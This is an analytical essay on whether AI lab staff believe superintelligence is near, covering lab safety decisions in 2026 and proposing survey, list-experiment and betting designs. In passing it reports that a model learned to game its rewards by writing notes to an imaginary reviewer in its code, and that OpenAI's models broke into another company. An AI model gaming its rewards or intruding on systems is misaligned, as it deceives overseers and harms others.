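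Anthropic's actions earlier in the year are more informative, because no public scandal had forced them. In April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and stopped work on most new product features. Some researchers temporarily moved from pretraining and reinforcement learning to safeguards. Anthropic explained that Mythos had become valuable enough to attract well-resourced attackers. This fits a company that expects its models to become extremely powerful, but any company with a very expensive trade secret would want to protect it.

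The February decision is similarly hard to interpret. Anthropic discarded the three days because Mythos Preview had learned to game its rewards, for example by writing notes to an imaginary reviewer in its code. Safety researchers worry about this habit because a more capable model might game its rewards in far more dangerous ways, but customers wouldn't want it in their code either.

OpenAI once promised 20% of its computing power to a team working on how to control superintelligence, and commenters in the same LessWrong discussion cite its failure to deliver as a typical broken promise. The company now accepts about 20% overhead on some parts of training to monitor its current models. The two percentages measure different things, but the contrast suggests that a lab devotes resources to safety more readily when its models have recently embarrassed it than when the danger is a superintelligence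 nobody has built.

### The promise Anthropic dropped

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for developing more dangerous models. It had previously promised not to train a model until it could be sure its safeguards would be good enough. Anthropic removed that commitment, and Nolan reports that it now promises transparency and safety efforts that match those of rivals. Jared Kaplan, the chief science officer, said it "wouldn't actually help anyone" if Anthropic stopped training while competitors went ahead.

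This looks like strong evidence that Anthropic doesn't take the danger seriously. One participant in the LessWrong discussion could recall only one exception to the rule that AI companies abandon expensive safety promises as soon as they have to pay for them. The exception was Demis Hassabis, who turned down higher offers for DeepMind and sold it to Google in return for an ethics board, and this person thought Google then broke its side of the bargain. Other companies have also been backing away from their commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

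But a company that expected AI to level off soon would have had little reason to drop the promise. It would have expected its models never to become dangerous enough for the promise to stop it from training them, so it could have kept the promise for publicity. Anthropic dropped it despite some damage to its reputation, which suggests that its leaders thought they might have to choose between keeping the promise and keeping up with competitors. The decision is therefore evidence that they are unwilling to sacrifice the lead, and weak evidence that they believe powerful AI is close.

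Kaplan's explanation also matches what Favaro and Clark wrote four months later. They say that one lab could pause immediately, but that this would mostly change who was in front. The company has at least been consistent about this since February, and a critic who calls its June paper a publicity stunt would expect less consistency. But the company can also use the same argument as an excuse to avoid any major sacrifice until everyone else makes one.

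### The statement of November 2026

The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that published the one-sentence warning about extinction in 2023, released a statement on 18 November declaring that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Anthropic's shares began trading the next day. More than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). The signers included Nate Soares, the psychologist Steven Pinker, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible.

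According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organizers accused Anthropic of warning about recursive self-improvement while presenting it to investors as a core advantage, of dropping its commitments to pause unilaterally, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

None of these charges is that Anthropic disbelieves in superintelligence. In its introduction, *The MisAnthropic Statement* takes for granted that the company and its rivals are racing to build superintelligence, and the charge of recklessness would be much weaker if they weren't. The statement is evidence that many critics think Anthropic wants superintelligence too much and fears it too little. It is uncertain whether any particular signer holds even that view, because Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said that members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything".

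An Anthropic spokesperson responded to criticism of this kind in late November but did not address the three charges. The spokesperson told Nolan that the company had tried to create "a race to the top on safety" by showing that a lab can build AI carefully and still succeed commercially. Amodei had given a longer defense in October, in which he listed safety decisions that had lost the company business, including holding back Mythos for four months and turning away firms under Chinese government control, according to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*.

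Four months is a long time in a race between labs, and it is much better evidence than the summer's pauses. But Amodei chose the list himself, a few weeks before asking the public to buy shares. Refusing Chinese customers is also evidence that he worries about misuse, which he could do without expecting superintelligence.

The record on lobbying is mixed. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that a draft bill from Anthropic was stronger than a rival proposal in some ways and weaker in others. He wasn't sure it would be better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law. He also credits the company with bold stands that required large sacrifices.

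So8res (2026) sets a more demanding test in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*. Lab leaders say they can't stop the race and can only run it more safely than their competitors. So8res is unsure whether that could justify building superintelligence, but argues that anyone who takes on that responsibility must do everything possible to change the circumstances. In September the television interviewer Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed AI could kill all humans. According to So8res, Amodei changed the subject, and came closest to answering when he said the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high".

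Three months earlier Amodei had estimated a 10 to 25% chance that AI causes civilization to collapse. Few people would call a 10 to 25% chance of a plane crash "not all that high". Someone doing everything possible to change the circumstances would presumably have repeated the number on television. His evasion suggests he was reluctant to alarm people, but it isn't much evidence that he had stopped believing the estimate, since he had already published it.

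### Why a believer still sells advertising

Skeptics often reason that if superintelligence were near, the labs wouldn't bother with advertisements, shopping tools or health features, because the business they were building would be meaningless in three years.

One answer is that the business pays for the three years, because investors want to see revenue. The cost of training the best models rises tenfold every two years, according to an estimate in the essay that named this fallacy, and a company that has promised its investors advertising revenue has to deliver it.

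Lab leaders may also sell advertising because they know they could be wrong about superintelligence. Suppose, with invented numbers, that they see an 80% chance of a superintelligence within five years that would make advertising revenue irrelevant. An advertising business costs $1 billion to build and earns $10 billion if superintelligence doesn't arrive. Its expected earnings are 20% of $10 billion, or $2 billion, so they should build it. They would have a financial reason to skip it only if they were more than 90% sure that superintelligence would arrive in that time. Advertisements in a chatbot therefore rule out little besides near-certainty.

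The leaders might also expect superintelligence to arrive but not to be very profitable. If several labs build it at about the same time, competition could drive the price down close to cost, and a company with loyal customers would do better than one with only a model. A leader who thinks a rival would misuse superintelligence also has to keep competing, which means raising money like everyone else.

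### How a company can depart from its staff

Even if a decision did reveal belief, we still wouldn't know whose belief it was. If most of OpenAI's staff think as little about the future as their colleague says, the two-week pause reflects the beliefs of the few people who ordered it. A company can also do something that nearly all of its staff oppose.

The essay about irresponsible companies and responsible employees starts from the fact that a company's owners can't lose more than they have invested, so financially the end of the world is no worse for them than bankruptcy. Suppose racing ahead carries a 5% chance of killing everyone, and going slowly carries a 10% chance of bankruptcy. In purely financial terms, racing is half as risky, but almost any employee with a family would choose to go slowly.

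The company can still end up racing without anyone planning it. It may hire people who think the danger is small, who dislike speaking up, or who can't afford to lose the job. An interviewer who looks for "culture fit" could select for these traits without noticing. And if the small team that studies the worst risks rarely talks to anyone else, an engineer like Dana may help with a dangerous project because all she sees is failing hardware.

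Employees may also keep working on a launch they oppose because they would have to refuse alone. Suppose twenty engineers are working on a launch, all twenty would rather cancel it, and the company can replace any one of them in a month. The first to refuse loses a salary and delays the launch by a month at most. If ten refused together, the launch might not happen, but none of them knows whether nine others would join. According to the essay, refusing alone is still worth something, because it delays the launch and the replacement is usually less skilled.

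Contracts can make objecting harder. *What could be more topical on the EAF* relays the claim that Anthropic included concealed non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements, and backed off only after the public criticized OpenAI for something similar. If people who leave can't criticize the company, those who stay are less likely to learn that others share their doubts.

A reader of the essay disagreed about which mechanism matters most. The reader thought that many employees support the risky choice, without the company overriding them, because they think someone worse would gain power if their company failed. The reader was worried that so many people at so many different companies believe this, since they can't all be working for the most responsible one.

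These mechanisms are easy to propose and hard to rule out. When someone looks for pressure on dissenters and finds none, a critic can always suggest that the pressure is more subtle. The harshest model in the LessWrong discussions has the same weakness. In that model, a lab's safety work is sincere, sometimes even at the top, but the lab will compromise or abandon it whenever it seriously threatens the lab's power. Sincere and insincere leaders would then behave identically, so we could not infer their beliefs from their conduct. The model's author did ask for counterexamples, but could think of only one, Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. That dispute is evidence of principle, but more about weapons and surveillance than about superintelligence.

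### Safeguards that companies may not pay for

Safety researchers who trust a lab's stated fears may also expect it to spend heavily on prevention. One writer in the field warns that researchers focus far too much on situations in which companies are willing to adopt expensive and inconvenient safeguards. One such safeguard is the safety case, in which a company must argue in detail that a system is safe enough to use before going ahead. A company in a hurry may accept only inexpensive measures that don't delay a release, such as automated monitoring.

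The writer blames silence both inside and outside the labs. Lab staff don't say how little delay their company would tolerate, because an honest description would make it sound reckless. Safety researchers outside the labs avoid the subject because they fear that discussing modest safeguards will make them acceptable. Some also hope that asking for a lot first will get them agreement to something smaller.

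If the writer is right, this error is much like the one in the overestimation claim, but it concerns the burdens labs will accept rather than what their staff believe. A safety researcher could be correct that 60% of a lab expects superintelligence and still design a safeguard that the lab will never use. The events of 2026 partly support the warning. OpenAI accepted a substantial burden of 20% on parts of its training, but only after its models had broken into another company.

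### Did belief help Anthropic catch up?

The commenter who thought that most AGI talk follows fashion also thought that stronger belief in superintelligence had helped Anthropic catch up with OpenAI and DeepMind from very far behind, or arguably overtake them. The commenter reasoned that people who think for themselves about advanced AI work out what comes next, and then often build it.

If so, safety researchers have sped up the technology they fear. They spread the idea of AGI when few others took it seriously, and some of them helped found the labs. The commenter counts founding a lab as capabilities work, and concludes that the safety community did a very significant share of all that work in the past decade.

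The other commenter in the exchange accepted much of this about the past. They recalled that in 2021 Beth Barnes, who founded METR, an organization that measures what AI models can do, had predicted that the safety researchers of the time would cause quite a bit of acceleration. They thought her forecast had held up well. But they expected much less acceleration from now on, because the idea is already common at the labs and one more believer makes little difference.

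The reply depends on which group we count. Suppose the number of researchers who talk about AGI has grown from 100 to 10,000, while the number who think about it independently has grown from 50 to 100. A newcomer would have added 1% to the first group early on and would add 0.01% now. An independent newcomer would have added 2% to the second group then and would add 1% now. These numbers are invented, but they show why the two commenters could disagree about the same converts. The first commenter thinks Barnes herself now underestimates how much METR speeds up AI, which would make sense if a few independent thinkers still matter a great deal.

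Anthropic had caught up by June 2026, when it was worth more than OpenAI and Howard was calling it the top lab. Belief in superintelligence is only one of several possible reasons, and each would leave different evidence.

| Possible reason for Anthropic's rise | What would support it |
|---|---|
| Its staff expected AI to do AI research, so they bet on coding early | Internal plans from before 2025 that give this reason |
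| Programmers and businesses were good customers | Plans from the same years that argue from revenue |
| The founders brought rare skills from OpenAI | Strong early models for the money spent, before the labs' strategies differed |
| A reputation for safety attracted staff and investors | Recruits and investors who turned down rivals and give this as their reason |
| Rivals lost people and time to internal conflict | Anthropic gaining most ground during those conflicts |
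| Luck | Labs with equally convinced founders that fell behind |

There is already some evidence for the last row. Taking superintelligence seriously isn't enough to make a lab the leader. Ilya Sutskever's Safe Superintelligence and Elon Musk's xAI also had founders who took it seriously, and neither was the top lab in June 2026. DeepMind had such founders too, and it is one of the labs that Anthropic is supposed to have caught by believing more.

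Favaro and Clark's figures help with the first row. Code output per Anthropic engineer stayed flat from 2021 to 2024 and began to climb in 2025, when Claude Code, the company's coding agent, appeared. By the second quarter of 2026 it was eight times the 2024 level, though Favaro and Clark warn that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. So any catching up Anthropic did before 2025 probably didn't come from Claude speeding up its engineers. After that, the speedup could have mattered a great deal, but a company that had built a coding agent purely to sell to programmers would have had the same benefit.

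If the fourth row is right, safety researchers are partly responsible, whether or not Anthropic's staff foresaw anything that others missed. When the company began, prominent people in the safety community recommended it to engineers, and wealthy allies invested. In that case, belief would have helped the company by attracting talent and money.

Catching up is also different from speeding up the whole field. If OpenAI and Google would have reached the same models at about the same time without Anthropic, its founders mostly changed who got there first. Favaro and Clark say something similar about a pause by one lab. But if Anthropic's arrival made the others go faster, its stopping alone might slow them down by more than the company admits. If stopping alone would achieve little, the safety researchers who helped build the company are responsible for less acceleration.

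## How to test whether safety researchers misjudge the labs

Nobody appears to have asked lab staff what they believe about superintelligence and, at about the same time, asked safety researchers what they think those staff believe. Until somebody does, each side can interpret every resignation, signature and training pause in its own way. The survey wouldn't be very hard to design, and researchers in neighboring fields have run similar ones. Getting enough lab staff to answer truthfully would be harder.

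### A paired survey

Half of the survey goes to lab staff, who answer at least one question on each of the five senses of taking superintelligence seriously. The other half goes to safety researchers, who predict the answers. The questions might look like this:

| Sense | Question for lab staff | Answer that counts as serious |
|---|---|---|
| Possible | Could machines ever greatly outperform the best human minds across nearly all fields? | Yes or probably |
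| Expected within a stated time | What is the chance that this happens by the end of 2036? | 50% or more |
| Effects far beyond human experts | Could such an AI do in five years what the best specialists would need a century to do? | Yes or probably |
| Shapes their work | In the past two years, have you changed project, team or employer mainly because you expect superintelligence? | Yes, with an example |
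| Dangerous | What is the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's prospects by 2100? | 10% or more |

A safety researcher would then see questions such as "What percentage of OpenAI's sales staff will say 50% or more?", with a separate prediction for each company and role. The measure of misjudgment is simple:

error = mean prediction − true share

A positive error supports the overestimation claim, and a negative one supports the underestimation claim.

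In an illustrative case, 400 lab staff answer the question about 2036, and 35% of them say 50% or more. The 150 safety researchers predict 60% on average, with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the error is 25 points. Chance could have affected both numbers, because another 400 staff or another 150 researchers would have answered a little differently. The standard error combines the two:

√(0.35 × 0.65 ÷ 400 + 0.20² ÷ 150) ≈ 0.029, or 2.9 points

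A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 19 to 31 points. If both groups were random samples and everyone replied, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce an error that large.

Breaking the results down by company and role takes many more people. With four companies and four roles, a sample of 400 staff would leave 25 in each group, and a result of 35% in a group that size has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Reducing the margin to 5 points would take about 350 people per group, or 5,600 in total, though small groups would need somewhat fewer.

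A mean can also hide errors that cancel out, since some safety researchers may underestimate how seriously the labs take superintelligence while others overestimate it. If the true share is 35%, and half of the researchers predict 10% while the other half predict 60%, the mean prediction is exactly right even though every researcher is off by 25 percentage points. Anyone running the survey should therefore also report the average size of the individual errors.

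The two groups also need to answer the same question. In a 2022 survey of their own field, a team of language researchers deliberately left AGI undefined and told respondents to use whatever definition they thought the field should use. That made sense for a survey about how a community talks, but it would be a mistake here. In the dispute over Dario Amodei's beliefs, people disagreed partly because they meant different things by "superintelligence". Many of the AI experts surveyed for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* had little exposure to basic safety concepts, so lab staff may not share the safety researchers' vocabulary either. Giving a definition to only a random half of the staff would show how much the wording matters.

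### How well people predict their colleagues

That 2022 survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, is also the closest precedent for the design. Michael, Holtzman and colleagues asked researchers in natural language processing, the study of how computers handle human language, whether they agreed with about thirty statements. The respondents then predicted what percentage of their colleagues would agree with each one. The analysis covered 327 people who had recently published at least two papers in the field's main venues.

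Researchers made their biggest mistake about scale. On average, they predicted that 47% would agree that existing techniques, given enough computing power and data, would be enough to solve practically any important problem in the field. Only 17% did. Researchers had heard a great deal about scaling at the time, and apparently judged how many people believed in it by how much it was discussed. Safety researchers would make the same mistake if they inferred conviction from how often lab staff mention AGI.

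But respondents correctly predicted that their field was split on whether AGI should be a significant priority (58% agreed that it should). They underestimated how many of their peers thought most research in the field was of dubious scientific value, which was 67%, or 19 points more than they had predicted. So a community can overestimate support for a fashionable opinion while underestimating support for one that people rarely voice.

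People who were more confident in their predictions were not more accurate. Those who were completely confident missed by 20.9 points on average, and those who were only slightly confident missed by 18.5. A paired survey should therefore not give extra weight to the safety researchers who are surest that they understand the labs.

Social scientists call one version of this mistake *pluralistic ignorance*, in which people misjudge what their own group privately thinks. *Social Sampling and Expressed Attitudes* defines the typical case as one where people who hold the majority opinion wrongly believe they are in a minority. For example, 60% of the engineers at a lab might doubt that superintelligence is coming, but keep quiet because everyone who speaks up sounds convinced. Each doubter would then conclude that most colleagues believe it is coming. The opposite could happen at a lab where most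 people are worried but nobody says so.

Much of the research on pluralistic ignorance concerns climate change. Americans underestimate popular support for climate policies by nearly half, according to *Americans experience a false social reality by underestimating popular climate policy support*. *What We Think Others Think and Do About Climate Change*, which covers 11 countries, found errors in both directions. People in seven countries underestimated how many others thought climate change was mainly human-caused, by as much as 12 points in Brazil. People in the other four overestimated it, by as much as 17 points in China. A study of the labs should therefore measure each company separately, because staff at one may hide beliefs that staff at another exaggerate.

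Supervisors don't seem to be much better than other employees at judging what most employees believe. *COVID-19, normative attitudes and pluralistic ignorance in employer-employee relationships* asked about 4,600 employees for their own attitudes on several workplace norms and what they thought most employees believed. On preventing short-time work, in which an employer temporarily cuts hours, the employees' own average was 2.88 on a four-point scale. Supervisors estimated the majority's attitude at 3.22, barely closer than everyone else's estimate of 3.24. A lab manager's account of what the staff believe may therefore deserve less trust than it usually gets.

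The paired survey should therefore also ask lab staff to predict one another's answers. If staff overestimate by 25 points, safety researchers who overestimate by the same amount may just be believing their friends at the labs. These predictions would also be useful to staff, since at least one Anthropic employee's decision to stay depends on what people at other labs believe.

Safety researchers should also answer all five questions themselves, because people tend to think that others resemble them. *Misperceptions About Others* (Bursztyn and Yang, 2022) reviewed studies that had measured 434 perceptions of other people, with over a million observations. Misperceptions were widespread, and much larger when people were judging a group they didn't belong to. The 2021 working paper adds that misperceptions rise with people's own attitudes. Safety researchers might assume that lab staff share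 their own view of whether superintelligence will arrive in 2029.

Researchers who study pluralistic ignorance often subtract a person's own attitude from their estimate of other people's. *I Want to but I Won't*, a paper about paternity leave in Japan, points out that people in very different positions can then get the same score. Someone who rates their own support at 6 and everyone else's at 4 scores the same as someone who gives 3 and 1. The paired survey should therefore keep both numbers.

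### What safety researchers got wrong about one another

Safety researchers have already taken a test of this kind about their own community. In spring 2024, AE Studio surveyed about 125 alignment researchers (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop 2024, *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*) and about 250 people in effective altruism. Respondents rated how much they agreed with a series of statements, then estimated how much their community as a whole would agree. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys* gives the results for both groups.

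Most alignment researchers did not expect AGI within five years, but they predicted that their colleagues generally did. Responses to the statement "I expect there will be superintelligent AI in the next five years" followed a similar pattern.

This is the same error that the overestimation claim describes, except that the safety researchers made it about other safety researchers, whom they presumably know better than they know Google's staff. If people are worse at judging outsiders, as Yang and Bursztyn found, their error about the labs could well be larger. It could also be in the opposite direction, since researchers who expect their colleagues to share their alarm may assume that lab staff don't.

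Other results from the same survey make it less likely that alignment researchers generally misjudge others' views. They predicted very accurately which research directions their colleagues considered promising. But they expected most colleagues to see safety work and capabilities work as incompatible, and most didn't. They also underestimated how hopeful the others were about making significant progress on alignment before AGI. So they thought the community was gloomier and more hurried than it was, but they were roughly right about the work itself, which people discuss in detail every week.

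Experts surveyed for *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) judged their peers more accurately. They forecast how widely the public would accept that digital minds exist, and predicted their peers' forecasts. AI research and policy experts predicted a median of 53.9% for their peers, and the actual median was 57.5%. Specialists in digital minds were further off, predicting 46.6% when the actual figure was 55%. Misjudging one's peers by 30 points is possible but far from inevitable, so we shouldn't assume that safety researchers are badly wrong about the labs without checking.

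AE Studio's survey also led to a dispute about whether its respondents had misjudged their own community. Respondents in effective altruism predicted that their community would consider AI risk and existential risk the most promising causes, but their own answers favored global health and animal welfare. In the comments on the Effective Altruism Forum copy of *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, a critic suggested that highly engaged members do put long-term causes first and that less engaged members don't. AE Studio replied that almost all of its sample was highly engaged. It also noted that respondents' predictions were closer to the result of a 2020 survey than their own answers were.

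That last fact can support either side. The community may have changed since 2020 without its members noticing. It's also possible that they were right about their community and that the people who filled in AE Studio's form were unusual. AE Studio recruited nearly all its respondents by posting on two forums, so it couldn't say how the people who ignored the posts would have answered.

### The people who don't reply

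A survey of lab staff would have the same problem, which could easily be bad enough to undo the illustrative result. Suppose the researchers invited 1,000 staff and the 400 who answered were 40% of that group. We would know that 140 agree (35% of 400) and 260 don't, but we would know nothing about the views of the other 600.

The true share could be anywhere from 14% (140 out of 1,000), if none of the 600 agree, to 74% (740 out of 1,000), if all of them do. The safety researchers' mean prediction of 60% could therefore be anywhere from 46 points too high to 14 points too low.

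Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, give the general rule for a poll whose authors know nothing about the people who didn't respond:

lowest possible share = share among those who replied × response rate

highest possible share = lowest possible share + proportion who didn't reply

The gap between the two always equals the proportion who didn't reply, which is 60 points here. Inviting more people doesn't narrow it. With 100,000 invitations and 40,000 replies, we would know the respondents' views almost perfectly, but the range would still be 14% to 74%. Dominitz and Manski apply their method to a summer 2024 New York Times and Siena College election poll, which reached 1,532 voters after calling more than 113,000. The newspaper reported a margin of sampling error of 2.8 points, but without any assumption about the people who didn't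 take part, the poll would be consistent with almost any result.

About a quarter of Anthropic's staff answered the company's own poll, so under the rule, the 91% that Sacher and colleagues reported becomes a range of roughly 23% to 98% for all staff.

Worst-case ranges are often too cautious to be much use. According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the statistician William Cochran tried them in 1953 on surveys with missing answers, then abandoned them for that reason. For the safety researchers' 60% to be correct in the example, about 77% of the people who didn't reply would have to agree, more than twice the share among those who did. That is possible, but it would need an explanation.

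A reasonable compromise is for both sides to agree in advance on how much the staff who didn't respond could plausibly differ from those who did. If both accept that between 15% and 50% of the non-respondents expect superintelligence by the end of 2036, then the true share among all staff is between 23% and 44%, and safety researchers have overestimated it by between 16 and 37 points.

There is some basis for choosing that range. Staff with little interest in superintelligence probably reply less often, which would make the share who take it seriously higher among respondents than among all staff. If so, a finding that safety researchers overestimate the labs is more reliable, because the true share is even lower than the measured one, and a finding that they underestimate the labs is less reliable. The bias could run the other way at a company where the most worried staff fear that their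 employer will see their answers.

It would be better for the researchers to pick 100 of the 600 silent staff at random and follow up with phone calls, an offer of several hundred dollars each, and a promise to take only five minutes. Suppose 80 of the 100 then answer, and 20 of them agree. Depending on the views of the 20 who still don't answer, between 20 and 40 of the 100 agree, so we can estimate that 20% to 40% of all the silent staff do. Combined with the staff who had already answered, that puts the share of all staff who agree between 26% and 38%, before allowing for chance. The 100 follow-ups would have narrowed the range from 60 points to 12, which tens of thousands of extra invitations could not have done.

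A high enough response rate would also show whether researchers overestimate or underestimate agreement, without any assumptions about nonrespondents. With 35% agreement among respondents and a mean prediction of 60%, the response rate would need to exceed about 62%. That may be hard to reach, since Michael and colleagues promised a $10 donation for each response and heard from only about 5% of the researchers they were targeting.

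They avoided the problem another way, by having people predict only the survey respondents' answers. Those answers are fully known, so the prediction error can be calculated exactly. Safety researchers could make the same kind of prediction, but they would have to guess which lab staff fill in surveys, and most would probably just think about lab staff in general.

Safety researchers can also fail to reply, and whoever runs the survey could choose an unrepresentative group of them. A commenter on *Survey of AI safety* made this complaint about a poll of the field's leaders. The commenter said the organizers had invited people partly because they shared a cluster of ideas, given them memos arguing for those ideas, and then presented the result as a consensus of leading thinkers. The commenter guessed that this cluster represented perhaps 30% of thinking in the field. If all 150 predictors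 came from a group like that, the survey would measure only that group's views of the labs. The researchers running the survey should draw names at random from the staff and author lists of many organizations, and report results separately for safety researchers who work inside labs.

### Would lab staff tell the truth?

Someone who replies may still not say what they believe. *When to Worry about Sensitivity Bias* (Blair, Coppock and Moor, 2020) argues that people misreport on a sensitive question only if they have someone's opinion in mind (possibly their own), think that person could learn their answer, think they know which answer that person would prefer, and expect to be worse off if they give a different one.

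An Anthropic engineer who doubts superintelligence could meet all four conditions in a survey run by the company, whose chief executive has told staff a great deal about what to expect. The engineer might therefore overstate their belief. At a company where "doomer" is an insult, a worried engineer might understate it. If the researchers pooled the answers from both companies, the errors could cancel out and the answers would seem honest overall.

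Anonymity helps people answer surveys honestly, but it may not be enough. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* recalled taking an August 2020 survey of alignment and strategy researchers, which they thought was anonymous. They still felt uneasy about giving their real probabilities, because the answers might make them or the community look a bit weird, though they gave them anyway. A recruiter at a lab might feel more uneasy than someone surveyed among people who work on the same problem.

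One technique for getting around this is the *list experiment*, which lets people reveal a belief without anyone learning who holds it. The researchers divide the staff at random into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as:

- I have worked at more than one AI company.
- I manage other people.
- I usually work from home on Fridays.
- I have lived in three or more countries.

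People in one group see four statements and say only how many are true of them, not which ones. People in the other group see the same four statements plus a fifth, "I expect superintelligence by the end of 2036," and also give only a number.

Suppose the first group's average count is 1.40 and the second group's is 1.72. Because the lists were assigned at random, the harmless statements should be true equally often in both groups. The extra 0.32 must come from the fifth statement, so about 32% of staff expect superintelligence by then. But a manager who saw that an employee had answered "2" couldn't tell whether that employee was one of them.

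Someone who reports a count of zero or five does reveal their answer to every statement, so the researchers should mix common statements with rare ones to make those counts uncommon. Ideally, some of the statements would rarely be true of the same person.

Blair and colleagues illustrate the technique with a survey of 1,927 Kenyans after the 2007 election. One version of the list added "You received money from a party or politician", and another added that the respondent had voted for a party or politician because of such money. When people were asked directly, the share who admitted receiving money was close to the list experiment's estimate, but the share who admitted that it had influenced their vote was much lower than the estimate. Both questions were about the same subject, but only the second was embarrassing enough to distort the direct answers.

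The counts from that survey also show how imprecise the method is. They imply that about 20% of people received money and about 23% voted because of it, though nobody can vote because of money they never got. The two estimates are too rough to show which percentage is higher.

This imprecision is the main drawback of list experiments. Only half of the sample sees the statement that matters, and the harmless statements add noise to the counts. With 2,000 people and typical lists, Blair and colleagues calculate a standard error of 4.09 points, against 1.10 for a direct question. The variance is the square of the standard error, so it is about 14 times as high. A list experiment would therefore need about 28,000 people to match the precision of a direct question to 2,000, which is more people than Anthropic and OpenAI employ together.

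With only 400 staff, the estimate of 32% would have a 95% interval from about 14% to 50%. Giving each person two different lists, with the sensitive statement added to only one, would roughly halve the variance and narrow the interval to about 19% to 45%, which is still very wide.

Direct questions can therefore give a more accurate estimate than a list experiment, even if some people answer dishonestly. According to the *Errata* to Blair and colleagues' paper, a list experiment with 1,000 people is more accurate only if dishonesty would distort the direct answers by more than 5.6 points. With 2,000 people the threshold is 3.9 points, and by the same arithmetic it would be about 9 points with 400. Blair and colleagues compared 30 years of list experiments with direct questions and found distortions typically smaller than 10 points. The largest were in surveys under authoritarian governments,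 where people overstated their support for the regime by about 14 points. An employer has much less power than a dictatorship, but lab employees with millions of dollars in shares might feel comparable pressure to hide their views.

List experiments also depend on people counting honestly. *Eliciting Information from Sensitive Survey Questions* (2020) shows that the difference between the two averages is generally biased if some people still misreport. An engineer who doesn't want to admit, even privately, that their work could be dangerous will leave that statement out of the count, because the list only hides their answer from other people.

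Researchers can recover some precision by also asking the question directly, as in *Combining List Experiment and Direct Question Estimates of Sensitive Behavior Prevalence* (2013). They count everyone who openly says yes, then use the list to estimate how many of the others secretly agree. Blair and colleagues report that this has reduced the variance by 12% to 50%. But the method works only if nobody says yes insincerely, and the overestimation claim is largely about people who do.

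The best way to survey a few hundred lab staff is probably to have an outside organization ask them directly and store no names. A list experiment makes sense only with thousands of respondents, or at a company where there is good reason to think many people are hiding what they believe.

### The same remark from different speakers

The paired survey would show whether safety researchers are wrong about lab staff, but not whether they apply the double standard alleged in the overestimation argument. A separate experiment could test for the double standard directly.

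Each safety researcher reads the same remark, such as "We could have systems well beyond us within ten years, and nobody here is ready." A random third learn that a lab engineer said it, a third that a university researcher did, and a third that a government official did. The researchers then estimate the chance that the speaker really expects superintelligence. Each should see only one version, because someone who saw all three would guess the purpose and try to look consistent. The signers' comments published with *Pacing the Frontier* could supply real remarks, with names and recognizable details removed.

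Suppose the researchers give the engineer a 65% chance of being convinced and the academic 45%. By Bayes' rule, that 20-point gap could be reasonable if lab engineers who say such things are more likely to believe them than academics who say the same. The gap proves bias in the engineer's favor only if it is larger than the real difference between the groups.

Measuring the real difference takes another survey. Engineers, academics and officials would read the same remark and say, anonymously, whether they might say something like it at work and whether they expect superintelligence. The people who would say it are the relevant ones, and the share of them who expect superintelligence is the correct answer for the experiment. The results might look like this, with all figures invented:

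| Speaker | Average chance that safety researchers give | Share who are really convinced | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab engineer | 65% | 50% | +15 points |
| University researcher | 45% | 35% | +10 points |
| Government official | 40% | 30% | +10 points |

The 20-point gap between the engineer and the academic shrinks to an unexplained gap of 5 points. In this case, safety researchers would be believing everybody too readily, with only a slight hint of a double standard. A critic who ran only the first part of the experiment would have reported a bias four times as large.

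Even the remaining 5 points could be due to chance. The 95% interval for this unexplained gap runs from about −9 to +19 points, assuming 50 safety researchers per version, answers that vary by about 25 points, and a comparison group of 200 real engineers and 200 real academics. To narrow this interval, the experimenters would need to recruit several times as many people or show each safety researcher a dozen remarks from various speakers.

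Safety researchers could just as easily be right about lab engineers and too dismissive of officials. That would also be a double standard, but it wouldn't support the overestimation claim, because they would be mistaken only about the officials.

People can allow for social pressure when they notice it. In an experiment from *Agenda Setting and The Emperor's New Clothes*, participants judged what group members privately thought of two designs and which they would vote for in public. When the situation involved someone popular, participants expected members to privately prefer the blue design but publicly vote for the yellow one. When that person was anonymous, participants expected members to vote for blue in public too.

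A version for the labs could vary the setting as well as the speaker. Half of the safety researchers who read the engineer's remark would learn that he made it at a company meeting with the chief executive listening, and the other half that he made it to an old friend over dinner. If both groups gave the same answer, they would be ignoring the pressure to fit in, as proponents of the overestimation argument claim they do. If the researchers trusted the dinner remark far more, that claim would be much harder to defend.

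### Savings, shares, bets and research

Lab staff's behavior could also show what they believe. Most of the obvious measures of it are hard to interpret, even though behavior might seem more trustworthy than any survey answer.

Someone who expects superintelligence in five years might stop paying into a pension because money may mean nothing by the time they retire, or save every dollar because wages are about to disappear. A study that treated impatience about money as a sign of this belief would probably classify many alignment researchers as skeptics. AE Studio found that they had very low discount rates, meaning that they would wait for a larger sum rather than take a smaller one now.

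Share sales are also hard to interpret. An engineer who thinks the lab will soon build superintelligence may keep their shares because the shares could become enormously valuable. Another with the same belief may sell them all because they want to quit, give the money away or enjoy it while they can. Someone else may sell to buy a house. A financial adviser would tell any of them to sell some shares anyway, since their salary already depends on the same company.

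Bets are better because their terms can isolate the belief. An ordinary bet that superintelligence will arrive is unattractive to someone who believes it will, because the winnings might be worthless by then. The skeptic should therefore pay first. Suppose a skeptic gives an engineer $1,000 today, and the engineer repays $3,000 at the end of 2036 if superintelligence hasn't arrived. Ignoring interest, the engineer gains on average if they think the chance of superintelligence by then is above two-thirds. At 80%, the expected repayment is only $600. Researchers could offer many engineers this bet with repayments of $1,500, $3,000 and $10,000, and estimate roughly how confident the engineers are from which offers they accept.

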